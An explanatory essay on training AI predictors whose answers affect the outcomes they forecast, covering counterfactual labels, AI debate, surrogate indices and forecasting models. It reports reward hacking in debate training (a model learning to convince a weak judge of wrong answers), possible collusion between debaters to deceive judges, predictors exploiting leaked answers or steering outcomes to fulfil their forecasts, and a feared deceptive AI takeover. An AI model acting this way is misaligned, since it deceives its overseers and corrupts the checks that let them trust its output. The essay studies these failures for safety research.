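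In the company example, investors who don't get the predictor's forecast do without one. Real investors would probably ask an analyst instead, just as the programmers in Italy looked for ways around the ban on ChatGPT. Suppose the company would make 6 if nobody read any forecast, and an analyst's forecast has the same influence as the predictor's. If the analyst forecasts 5, the company makes 4.2 + 3 = 7.2 in the unread world, so a computed label of 6 would be too low by 1.2.

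The usual remedy is to model people's behaviour too, by adding an equation for whose advice they follow when the predictor's answer is missing. But if everyone has used the predictor for years, the records contain few examples of people doing without it. The best evidence would come from occasions when the operators withheld an answer, but computed labels were meant to make withholding answers unnecessary.

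Even the occasions when an answer was withheld show only how people manage without that one answer. If the predictor had never existed, many more analysts would still be in business, with years of extra experience, and a model fitted to those occasions would leave them out.

### Scenarios checked against a pandemic

Epidemiologists have made calculations like these on a large scale. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked research groups to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under stated assumptions, such as how many people would get vaccinated. A scenario projection resembles a computed label because it estimates what would happen under conditions that may never occur. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared fourteen published rounds of projections with what happened between 2021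 and early 2023.

Howerton and colleagues first had to find the scenarios that came close to reality, because a projection for conditions that never occurred cannot be scored. They judged only 31% of the scenario-weeks (one scenario in one week) plausible enough. Each round had four competing scenarios, most of which could not have happened, so this percentage should not be read as a success rate. The scenarios often covered sensible ranges. For 14 of the 19 assumptions that could be checked, the real value fell between the scenarios' high and low values for at least most of the period. But in half the rounds, a new variant that no scenario had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the start.

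For the plausible weeks, the evaluation of the combined projections was mixed:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Actual case numbers inside the 95% range | 79% of the time (about 40% for a typical individual model) |
| Error compared with assuming that cases stay level | 46% lower |
| Error compared with forecasts made four weeks ahead | 48% higher |
| Periods of rising numbers correctly identified | 24% |

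The first three rows are for cases, and the last combines cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The comparison with four-week forecasts is somewhat unfair to the scenarios, because the forecasters could use more recent data for most of the period.

The researchers' projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though they had chosen a good range for how easily the variant spread. Howerton and colleagues think the likely causes include unexpectedly rapid loss of vaccine protection and changes in people's behaviour when cases were low in early summer. Projections can also be accurate despite wrong assumptions. In 43% of the comparisons, the scenarios closest to reality did not produce the most accurate projections.

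Unlike these researchers, developers who compute a label afterwards know which variants appeared and when. They can include the variants as background conditions, provided the predictor's answer did not affect them. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the old scenarios with corrected assumptions to test the models separately from the guesses about the future. The projected difference between two scenarios may be more reliable than either projection, because some errors cancel out, but the evaluation did not measure this.

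Still, Howerton and colleagues could check the projections only where a scenario came close to reality. That never happens with the unread world once people have read the answer, so developers have to trust the model for the computed label. They can test the model on other questions, whose answers they withheld.

### Can language models do the calculation?

Nobody has written equations for most of what a government might ask about, so developers might describe the situation in words and ask a language model to carry out the three steps. Raghavan and colleagues tested a simple form of this with 2,377 short stories. They asked each model to rewrite a story as if one event had been different, and counted the rewrite as correct only if it changed everything that depended on the event and nothing else.

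The three leading models in the test, GPT-5.4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were right 54% of the time on average. Newer models have since replaced all three and may score differently. Gemma-27B, a much smaller model, was right 48% of the time, which suggests that size alone did not help much.

The most common mistake was changing events that the intervention could not have affected. In one story, a professor has noticed that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on his way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked what would have happened if he had listened to music, Gemini changed the sky in the story to clear. In another story, a surgeon schedules an operation because a scan shows a broken leg. When asked what would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy, Claude removed the fracture from the story.

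These mistakes would be serious in a counterfactual label. If companies do well in quarters when many people read their forecasts, a language model asked to imagine a forecast unread might also remove whatever else made the quarter good. The label would then describe an ordinary quiet quarter instead of the same quarter without readers.

Language models can learn the three steps in simpler settings. Miller and colleagues trained a small model with the same architecture as GPT-2 on invented data of the form y = βx + u. The model saw up to about 50 pairs of x and y, and had to say what y would have been in one of them if x had been different. This required working out β from all the pairs and the chance term u from the one in question. With enough pairs, the model's error was close to the lowest possible. But this task differs from the climate question in that x, y and β determine u exactly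 and the researchers could calculate the correct answer for every training example.

A test that works without knowing the correct answers would be especially useful for the unread world. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question, change one detail and ask again, then undo the change and ask a third time. The first and third answers should agree. They tried this with six fairly small open models on maths and programming problems, and found that the more accurate models were not always more consistent. Accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a change and its reversal.

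However, consistency does not show that the intermediate answer is right. A model that ignored both changes would pass the check, as would the developers who underestimated the forecast's effect on profits. If a company made 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6, the developers would calculate that it would have made 6.86 had nobody read the forecast, when the true figure is 6. Adding their estimate of the forecast's effect back in would give 0.7 × 6.86 + 0.5 × 6, which is 7.8 again.

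## Replacing a distant outcome with a nearer label

Withholding an answer and computing the unread world both aim at the real outcome. Developers can also change the label. Instead of F(unread), they train the predictor on some quantity L that they can obtain much sooner. If x is what the predictor knows when it answers, squared error teaches it to answer E[L | x]. This is the right answer only if

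E[L | x] = E[F(unread) | x]

Any difference between the two sides of this equation becomes an error in the predictor's answers, and as with interference, more labels don't remove it. How far we can trust a nearer label therefore depends on how good our reason is for believing the equation.

### What a person would say after long thought

The considered opinion of a well-informed person is an obvious candidate for L. Christiano proposed it for systems that act on their own, for instance by trading assets or operating heavy machinery. He calls the arrangement a human in the counterfactual loop. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a copy of his essay on a reference website, describes the procedure:

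1. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives a verdict, possibly long after the system has acted.
3. Whether or not the coin comes up heads, the system predicts what the person would say if it did, and acts on that prediction.

If people judge 0.001% of decisions, a system that makes ten million decisions a year needs about 100 human verdicts, so a person can spend hours on each. A capable system may need even fewer. In Christiano's example, someone asks for care with some boxes. The system can work out that this person would object to dropping them, even if it has never seen a verdict on dropped boxes.

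This procedure produces a label quickly because it doesn't use the result of the decision. If a panel of experts spends forty hours on a question about climate policy, the label is ready in a week or two, whether the policy takes five or fifty years to work.

Collecting the nearer label also doesn't require withholding an answer from users each time. A panel that hasn't read the predictor's answer can give its verdict while everybody else reads and uses that answer. The panel can also judge questions that developers have made up, but its work takes time. At forty hours per label, 300 labels would take one expert about six years of full-time work, or ten experts about seven months.

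However, the predictor now learns what the panel would say. Suppose the true expected benefit of a policy is 10, but panels put it at 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A single panel's typical error is then √(4 + 16), or about 4.5. A predictor that has learned from many panels answers 12 and is off by only 2, so it is more accurate than a typical panel. But it still has the panels' shared error, and training would penalise it for correcting that error, because answering 10 would raise its expected squared error against the panels' verdicts from 16 to 20.

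Arbital presents a related limit as an advantage. If the predictor is strong, the system fails only when it mispredicts the person or when the person would have made the same mistake. That is reassuring when the alternative is a fixed rule for trading assets, but less useful when people ask a predictor a question because they can't answer it themselves.

Christiano also suggests an experiment in which developers would record the circumstances of a decision, have people deliberate about it at length, and compare how well an AI system and a person in a hurry predict what they conclude. This would show whether the system can stand in for deliberation, but not whether deliberation gets the right answer, which developers can find out only by waiting for outcomes.

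The considered judgement equals the distant outcome on average only if people who think for long enough make no shared mistakes. Nobody has a record of successful fifty-year forecasts about climate policy that would support this assumption. It is more plausible for the question of what counts as a good result, because that is partly a matter of judgement, so the panel's opinion is close to what the label is meant to measure. Even so, the people alive in fifty years may judge differently.

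### Letting two systems argue

If a question is too hard for a panel to answer, the panel may still be able to judge an answer that somebody else has worked out. After their hundred-year climate example, Everitt and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal by Irving and others in which two systems each suggest a course of action and then argue against the other's suggestion. The user picks a winner, and the winning system gets the reward without anybody waiting for the actual result. Everitt and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the winning answer is correct.

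Here the judge reads the answers, so the predictor can again influence its own label, which withholding was meant to prevent. Debate instead relies on an opposing system, which is rewarded for exposing a persuasive but false answer. This assumes that a judge who has heard both sides picks the answer that the outcome would prove right.

Two experiments with human judges compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. They ran 448 sessions with debate and 448 with a single adviser. In the debate sessions, participants judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

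*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Its human experiments had 507 participants in total, none of them experts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and participants chose between a true statement and a false one. In both experiments, a judge who guessed would be right about half the time.

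| Share of correct judgements | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. The 16-point gain in the third row is partly due to a low starting point, and after the argument, debate and the single adviser were only about 9 points apart. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so chance could explain a 9-point gap. Having judges decide separately and then vote improved the results, but letting them discuss the debate with each other did not.

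The results for single advisers show how easily an answer can change its own label. In the COVID-19 experiment, when the judge started out right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge was still right at the end in only 49% of 140 sessions.

Labels that are right 70% of the time can still be useful if the mistakes are random. Reaching the same precision as with error-free labels then takes about 1/(2 × 0.7 − 1)² times as many yes-or-no labels, or roughly six times as many. At 57.6% accuracy, it takes about 43 times as many. But judges' mistakes aren't random. Rahman and colleagues chose their participants because people with similar beliefs tend to err in the same direction, and a predictor would learn those errors.

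Developers could keep only the labels that judges are sure about. In a pooled sample from Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 61% to 75% when they kept only the 28% of judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But good performance on the remaining questions is weak evidence of good performance on those that left judges unsure, which probably include the one about climate policy.

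### Debate between AI systems during training

Training needs thousands of labels, so developers would like a weaker AI model to be the judge. Carro and colleagues found mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge's accuracy was measured with equal weight given to right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised this accuracy by 7 to 16 points for three of five combinations of models, compared with a format where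 only the solver argued, and made no noticeable difference for the other two.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five combinations. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

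These experiments tested judges on fixed models. In training, the predictor adapts to the judge, which may make an initially accurate label unreliable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, using the verdicts of a weaker, unchanging judge as the reward. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to convince it of wrong ones, so the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the judge also saw a critique, its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

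The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

Debate worked only with limits on the players. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but prevented some detailed explanations that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

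A more capable pair of debaters might also stop competing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that its debate experiments assume two real opponents, and that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. Rewards that always add up to the same total, as in the mathematics experiment, discourage collusion within one debate but don't rule it out if the debaters care about later debates.

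Researchers in all of these experiments already knew the right answers from fact-checked claims, hidden test cases or solved problems, and someone could in principle have shown the judge the decisive evidence. For a fifty-year climate question, much of that evidence doesn't exist yet. A debater can point out that a policy contradicts known physics or relies on a misread study, but neither debater can present evidence from the voters of 2060. Debate can therefore eliminate some bad answers, but its winner is not necessarily the policy with the best outcome. Rahman and colleagues extended their work to claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, and people could already check those claims.

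### Building the label from simpler questions

Dividing the question can also help a judge. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of this called iterated distillation and amplification. The user breaks a hard question into easier ones, existing systems answer them, and the user combines the results into a best guess. Developers then train a more powerful system to answer the hard question directly, using the guess as the label, so nobody has to wait for an outcome. That system can help answer the parts of still harder questions, and the process repeats.

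The label is right if the answers to the parts are right and the user combines them correctly. Errors in the parts can compound. Suppose an estimate of future emissions is the product of population, income per person and emissions per unit of income. If all three estimates are 10% too high, the result is 33% too high. If each is typically off by 10% but the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result is typically off by about 17%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns about the first situation, where shared uncertainty makes it hard to combine judgements into an overall assessment.

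*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested decomposition with human participants. GPT-5-mini broke each question into parts, answered them, referred the parts where its confidence was lowest to a person, and then combined all the answers. The test covered 191 questions on which the model's confidence was already low.

Compared with people working without help, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that require a search, 25 points on questions about long texts, and 18 points on expert-level exam questions. It did not rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the model divided the subject of each conversation into parts, which doesn't reveal whether someone in it is lying. The figures are rough because only about 10 to 30 questions came from each of the six sets.

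Only some questions divide well, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) regards it as an open question which ones do. It also notes that all methods of this kind eventually rest on a human judgement that can fail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that experts may still disagree about the parts. Dividing a question helps as long as people judge each part more accurately than the whole.

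People can check some parts of the climate question now, such as how much carbon dioxide a power station emits. Other parts, such as "Will later governments keep this policy?" and "What will replace the industries it closes?", have the same fifty-year horizon as the original question. Decomposition shows where the distant outcome matters but doesn't provide a label for it. Its premise fails for the parts with the fifty-year horizon, and the final answer depends on them.

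### Measuring something earlier

A surrogate outcome replaces the distant outcome with an earlier measurement of the world, rather than with an opinion, as human judgement does. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure a tumour's size instead of waiting to see how long the patient survives.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method uses two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who received a treatment and the early measurements S, but not the late outcome Y. The other is a set of older records with S and Y but no information about the treatment. The calculation has three steps:

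1. Use the older records to estimate μ(s) = E[Y | S = s], the average late outcome for each combination of early measurements. This is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate μ(S) for every participant in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average for untreated participants from the average for treated ones.

If the relationship is linear, this amounts to multiplying the treatment's early effect by a slope from the records. The researchers can also account for each person's characteristics before the treatment.

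The result equals the treatment's true effect on the late outcome under three assumptions. The experiment must have assigned the treatment fairly, for instance at random. The relationship between S and Y must be the same in the experiment as in the records (comparability). The key assumption is surrogacy, meaning that once we know S, also knowing whether somebody received the treatment does not help us predict Y.

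Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed both groups for nine years. The programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to recover this figure from only the first few quarters of Riverside results, using records of 13,725 people in three other places to estimate the index.

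| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| Measured over all 36 | 6.4 points | |

After six quarters, the index gave an estimate within 0.3 points of the true figure, seven and a half years before that figure could be measured. The early effect faded, so assuming it would last would have given an estimate nearly double the true figure.

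The six quarters were also part of the 36-quarter average that the index predicted, which made the prediction somewhat easier. A direct test found no clear violation of surrogacy at six quarters but found a violation of comparability. Without assuming surrogacy, the data are consistent with any effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points, so most of the precision comes from that assumption.

### A route that the early measurement misses

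For a counterfactual label, reading the answer plays the part of the treatment. The operators withhold an answer, measure S in the unread world after five years, and use μ(S) as the label instead of waiting for the outcome after fifty. Surrogacy requires that

E[F | S, read] = E[F | S, unread]

Suppose S is the percentage by which a country has cut its emissions after five years. In past records, each percentage point is associated with 2 units of benefit after fifty years, so μ(S) = 2S. When governments read the predictor's answer, they close coal plants faster, but they pay for it by cancelling research into energy storage. Losing that research reduces the benefit by 8 units decades later but doesn't affect emissions in the first five years.

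| | Nobody reads the answer | Governments read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions after five years | 10% | 12% |
| Benefit predicted by the index | 20 | 24 |
| Later loss from cancelled research | 0 | 8 |
| Actual benefit after fifty years | 20 | 16 |

According to the index, reading the answer adds 4 units of benefit, but it actually removes 4. If two countries both cut emissions by 12%, the one that read the answer ends up with 16 units and the other with 24, so the emissions cut, S, does not capture every way that reading the answer affects the benefit.

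The label for withheld answers is still correct in this example, because 2 × 10 is the actual benefit when the answer is not read. But it is correct only because the slope of 2 came from countries that had not read an answer. If the predictor has been in use for decades, the records may come from countries that had read one, and old answers then affect the labels through those records. In this example, such records show a benefit of 16 after a cut of 12%, a ratio of 1.33, so the label for a withheld answer becomes 13.3 instead of 20.

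Scoring answers by their early results is worse when people have read the answers. The predictor would get a higher score for the answer that leads people to cancel the research, and training would make such answers more likely. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks on informative advertisements, which will overrate clickbait because clickbait gets clicks without purchases.

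Adding measurements to the index helps. If it also included spending on storage research, and the records showed what that spending is worth later, the index could account for the missing 8 units. But people can only measure the routes they know about. Athey and colleagues prove that if the outcome can take any value and surrogacy may fail by any amount, the data can't rule out any effect. The data also can't show whether surrogacy holds until the late outcomes arrive.

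Surrogacy can also fail when no route is missed. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this can happen when the early and late outcomes have hidden common causes. Rich countries, for example, might cut emissions early and also cope better with warming later. Early cuts would then look more beneficial in the records than they were. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a correction for such hidden causes, but it requires further assumptions.

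Technology companies routinely use surrogates, often in a simple form. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that practitioners may use the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as an estimate of the long-run effect. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tested the full method at Netflix by comparing an index based on two weeks of data with results after two months. Of the changes the index would have approved, 79% also passed after two months. The index would have approved 65% of all the changes that passed after two months. This accuracy is good enough for a company that can run hundreds of experiments and reverse its mistakes.

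Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of surrogate indices, each checked against long-term results in several studies. Such a library could make this kind of label trustworthy for job training, where many programmes resemble each other and nine years is long enough to see the result. A library for climate policy would have to contain many policies from the 1970s or earlier whose effects people have followed for fifty years, under conditions similar to today's. Surrogacy may hold approximately for the physical part of the question, since the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide hardly depends on which policy led to the emissions. It is much less likely to hold for the effects of an answer on research, industries and elections, and nobody has yet identified early measurements that would capture those effects.

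## Training on past records and asking about an unread world

Past records contain real outcomes, whereas nearer labels replace them with something else. A predictor cannot have influenced outcomes that occurred before it existed. For a predictor built in 2026, a company's published profit for 2015 is therefore already F(unread), the outcome when nobody reads the prediction. Developers can train on past questions without withholding any answers, then ask the finished predictor about a future in which nobody reads its prediction.

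Training on past records supplies far more labels than withholding. Suppose the archives cover fifty years, with 20 ten-year questions for each year. The 800 questions from the first forty years already have known outcomes, because at least ten years have passed since each one. At 1% withholding, collecting that many labels would take about 4,000 years. Past labels are also harder to tamper with. They existed before training began, so no answer can alter them and nobody has to guard a scorer for decades.

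Past records help less with the climate question. A century of records contains about fifty starting years with a known outcome fifty years later. But the fifty-year periods starting in 1950 and 1951 share 49 years, so these labels are far from independent. The records also show only what happened under the policies that governments chose.

A predictor trained this way learns the average past outcome for each set of circumstances x. To be right about the future unread world, it needs

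E[F | x, past] = E[F(unread) | x, future]

The equation can fail because the world has changed. Even if it holds, the predictor may answer a different question from the one its users meant, because the records don't determine how it should treat its own influence.

### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Some developers already train language models to forecast in this way. They collect questions with known outcomes, such as whether a certain party won an election, and give the model only information from before the outcome. The model states a probability, and developers score it with a proper scoring rule, commonly the Brier score. This is the squared error of the probability, so a model that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

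Leaked answers can make a forecasting model look better than it is. The model may have read about the outcome during its original training, or its search tool may return an article from after the event. Suppose a model has no forecasting ability and answers 50% to every question, except for the 20% of questions where the answer has leaked, which it gets exactly right. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, compared with 0.25 without leaks, so it appears to have some skill. Further training on such questions would reward it for finding leaks. Developers can avoid most leaks by using questions that opened after the model's training text ends and limiting its searches to web pages archived before the outcome.

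Leaks are much harder to avoid over long horizons. To train a model to forecast the results of a 1976 climate policy, developers would have to exclude everything written since 1976 from its training data. That would leave far less text to learn from and omit most of modern climate science.

AI forecasters were close to the best humans by mid-2026. The forecasting website Metaculus holds a tournament of about fifty questions each season, and in the spring one, humans took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters are usually general language models with added software that guides their research. Their results therefore don't show how much training on resolved questions contributes.

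With so few questions, luck matters a lot. Midway through the summer tournament, only two humans and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's systems had fallen to 40th. Astral Codex Ten estimates, by extending a trend line, that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for top professionals.

These results answer an older doubt about language models. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) were unsure whether a model trained only on past text would predict the future or instead describe an alternative present in which the events had already happened. An early model, text-davinci-002, often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The tournaments show that current systems can forecast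 events that occur after their training data ends, at least over a few months. But Astral Codex Ten notes that there is less evidence about long-term questions about a whole society.

As AI forecasts become more influential, new records also begin to reflect their effects. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and had already taken all the easy money there. If so, its bets changed the market's prices, and developers can't treat those prices as labels from an unread world, where no one has acted on AI forecasts, when they train the next model.

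After some philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections, Astral Codex Ten also asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. One AI system answered 7%, another 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody can check these answers until 2040. The question also did not specify whether to account for the effect of people reading the answer. If donors read "7%" and stopped giving, the chance would fall.

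### Why the records don't settle which world to predict

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* objects to training on historical data mainly because it leaves unclear whether the predictor will take its own influence into account. The predictor's answers never affected the outcomes in the records, so training doesn't teach it to consider that influence. Hubinger and colleagues add that training doesn't teach it to ignore its influence either, because the records contain no case where an answer could have changed the outcome but didn't.

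The company in the earlier example makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast if people read one. Three different predictors would all answer 6 for such a company in the records.

| What the predictor has learned to predict | Answer for a past company | Answer once people read its forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The profit if nobody reads a forecast | 6 | 6 |
| The profit after people read its own forecast | 6 | 10.5 |
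| The profit after people read a simple stand-in forecast of 4 | 6 | 6.6 |

The third predictor follows a suggestion in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. When it models the future, it replaces its own answer with a simpler system's, so it doesn't have to predict its own prediction. All three predictors have the same error on every past question, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more records. Predicting only averages helped with the two coin models, but it doesn't help here because the three predictors give different averages.

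There is some reason to expect training to produce a predictor that simply reports its estimates. A predictor that chooses whichever answer will score best must also estimate the probabilities, then do a further calculation that never improves its score on past questions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* therefore regards honest reporting as the simpler policy, which training may favour. But this doesn't determine which world the estimates are about, and an accurate picture of the real world includes people reading the predictor's answers.

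The records can't rule out more active forms of influence either. A predictor might use later answers to make its earlier predictions come true. In training, it would do as well as a predictor that wouldn't do this, because it never had the opportunity.

A few withheld answers can provide the missing evidence. Suppose each profit typically differs from its expected value by 4. The average of 13 labels from similar companies then has a typical error of about 1.1, which is small compared with the difference of 4.5 between the first two predictors' answers. Developers could learn how profits behave from the records, and withhold answers only to check which world the predictor is describing. At 100 labels a year, collecting 13 would take less than two months, plus the wait for the accounts. Developers could not collect even 13 labels for the climate question.

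### Telling the predictor that nobody will read its answer

Users could also state in the question which world they mean. Astral Codex Ten counts this as an advantage of AI forecasters over prediction markets. A user can ask what a decision would cause, even though nobody will be able to score the answer. Whether the system answers the intended question depends on how it interprets the wording.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a language model as a predictor that treats its prompt as an observation, infers what kind of world would have produced it, and predicts what else would be true there. They worry that if the prompt indicates that nobody is reading the answers of a powerful and useful predictor, the model could explain this by inferring that a deceptive AI system has already taken over, and then predict what that system would write.

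A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the model puts the chance of such a takeover at 1 in 10,000, and the chance that people would then stop reading the answers at close to 1. If there is no takeover, it puts the chance that people ignore the answers for some ordinary reason at 1 in 100,000. Given that nobody reads the answers, it should put the chance of a takeover at about 91%.

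A random draw fixes this, as in the counterfactual oracle. People commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain value, and then state in the prompt that it has produced that value. Nothing in the world causes a truly random number, so it provides no evidence about takeovers, and the chance stays at 1 in 10,000. With the random draw, observing that nobody reads the answer has the same effect on the forecast as intervening to keep it unread.

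But the model can't verify that the number was random. If it believes that a hostile system would rig the generator to hide the output, and the draw hides 1% of outputs, the chance of a takeover given that the output is hidden rises from 0.01% to about 1%. A draw that hides half the outputs would raise it only to 0.02%, but users would then lose half their answers. Hubinger and colleagues raise the same concern about tampering without giving numbers.

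Hubinger and colleagues raise two further objections to asking a model to assume that people ignore its output. If the prompt describes something very unlikely in reality but certain in a simulation, the people in the predicted world may conclude that they are being simulated and change their behaviour. A hidden answer can also still influence people if another AI system predicts what it would have been and they read that prediction. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore pessimistic about this approach, and see more hope in asking about a world with no powerful AI systems.

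That world may be too different from ours to be useful. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that researchers in a world without AI might still do good work on AI safety, but would not produce good policies for delaying advanced AI. For the climate question, a forecast for a world with no powerful AI until 2076 might leave out many of the technologies and industries that a policy would affect.

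Another option is to ask only about the past, which the predictor's answer can't affect. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking about either the period between the end of the training data and the building of the model, or an altered version of an earlier period. The first period is too short for a climate policy to show results. With the second, users could ask what would have happened if governments had adopted a certain policy in 1976. But the model was trained on records of what did happen, which may bias its answer towards real events.

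### Silence as a default in the predictor's calculation

The sequence predictor described earlier learned from a signal that marked withheld predictions. Armstrong also proposes a version without an explicit signal, for a predictor that has a causal model of the world. This predictor chooses the answer that would best fit the outcome if the answer were withheld.

He extends this to any route of influence that designers want a system to ignore. Let a be the system's answer, b what people read, and S the score. The designers choose a default answer, such as silence. The system then picks the a that maximises

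Σ P(b = β | default) × E[S(F, a) | b = β, a]

where the sum runs over all the possible values β of b. The system takes the probabilities of what people read from the default, and uses its actual answer only to calculate the score. In the company example, people read nothing under the default, so the profit is 6 and the best answer is 6. If the first factor depended on a instead of the default, the formula would give the ordinary expected score, and the system would take its influence on readers into account.

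The expectation on the right of the formula is defined only if anything people might read under the default could also be what they read after any other answer. If the default is silence, people must therefore sometimes read nothing even though the system has given an answer, which occasional withholding ensures. Without withholding, the system has to rely on its causal model for cases it has never observed, with the limits described earlier.

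### Released answers as interventions

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, in which the predictor's questions distinguish between releasing an answer and withholding it. The design starts with a fixed dataset of statements about the world. It records most sources as claims that somebody made and counts only measurements, computations and proofs as facts. The predictor can therefore learn that an author wrote something false without having to treat it as true.

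Bengio and colleagues then assume a prior, which assigns a probability to every causal model under consideration before the data are taken into account. It might, for example, favour models with short descriptions. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the dataset to give the posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the data. Training moves the predictor towards this posterior by minimising an objective that is zero if the two match exactly and positive otherwise.

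A released answer is a separate variable in this framework, and releasing it is an intervention. The variable can also take the value "noprediction", meaning that the system releases no answer. Although Bengio and colleagues work with probabilities of true-or-false statements, the company example illustrates the idea:

| Question to the predictor | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What profit will the company make, given do(noprediction)? | 6 |
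| What profit will it make, given do(release 6)? | 7.8 |
| Which forecast q is still right, given do(release q)? | 10.5 |

The first question is explicitly about the unread world, so users no longer have to guess which world the answer describes. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish between withholding one answer while releasing others as usual and withholding every answer. This is the same distinction as the one in the section on interference, between the label a scorer records and the label from a fully unread world.

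Stating the question clearly doesn't ensure a correct answer, because the fixed dataset contains no outcomes that followed the finished predictor's own answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small, artificial cases in which a prediction affects its outcome. For instance, developers could announce forecasts to participants in a trading game and record how prices react. The paper mentions these toy cases only briefly and doesn't specify how many are needed or how varied they should be. It also suggests using parts of the causal models to generate practice questions about interventions.

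The design also requires past and future to share mechanisms. For every future variable, there must be a past variable that responds to its causes in exactly the same way. If the predictor learned from the records how investors respond to a credit rating, it could use the same mechanism for investors who read its forecast. New evidence can change the predictor's beliefs about which mechanism is right, but the mechanisms themselves must stay the same.

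By default, the system would not tell users the unread profit. Bengio and colleagues require that a released answer still match the predictor's forecast after the predictor accounts for the release. In the table, that answer is the 10.5 in the last row. If several answers meet this consistency condition, separate software chooses between them by explicit, auditable criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm.

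A safety check called a guardrail also uses the predictor's answers about silence. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the chance of a specified harm with and without its release. It measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If releasing an answer would raise the chance from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it. A predictor that underestimates how people react to its answers would therefore underestimate the danger of releasing them.

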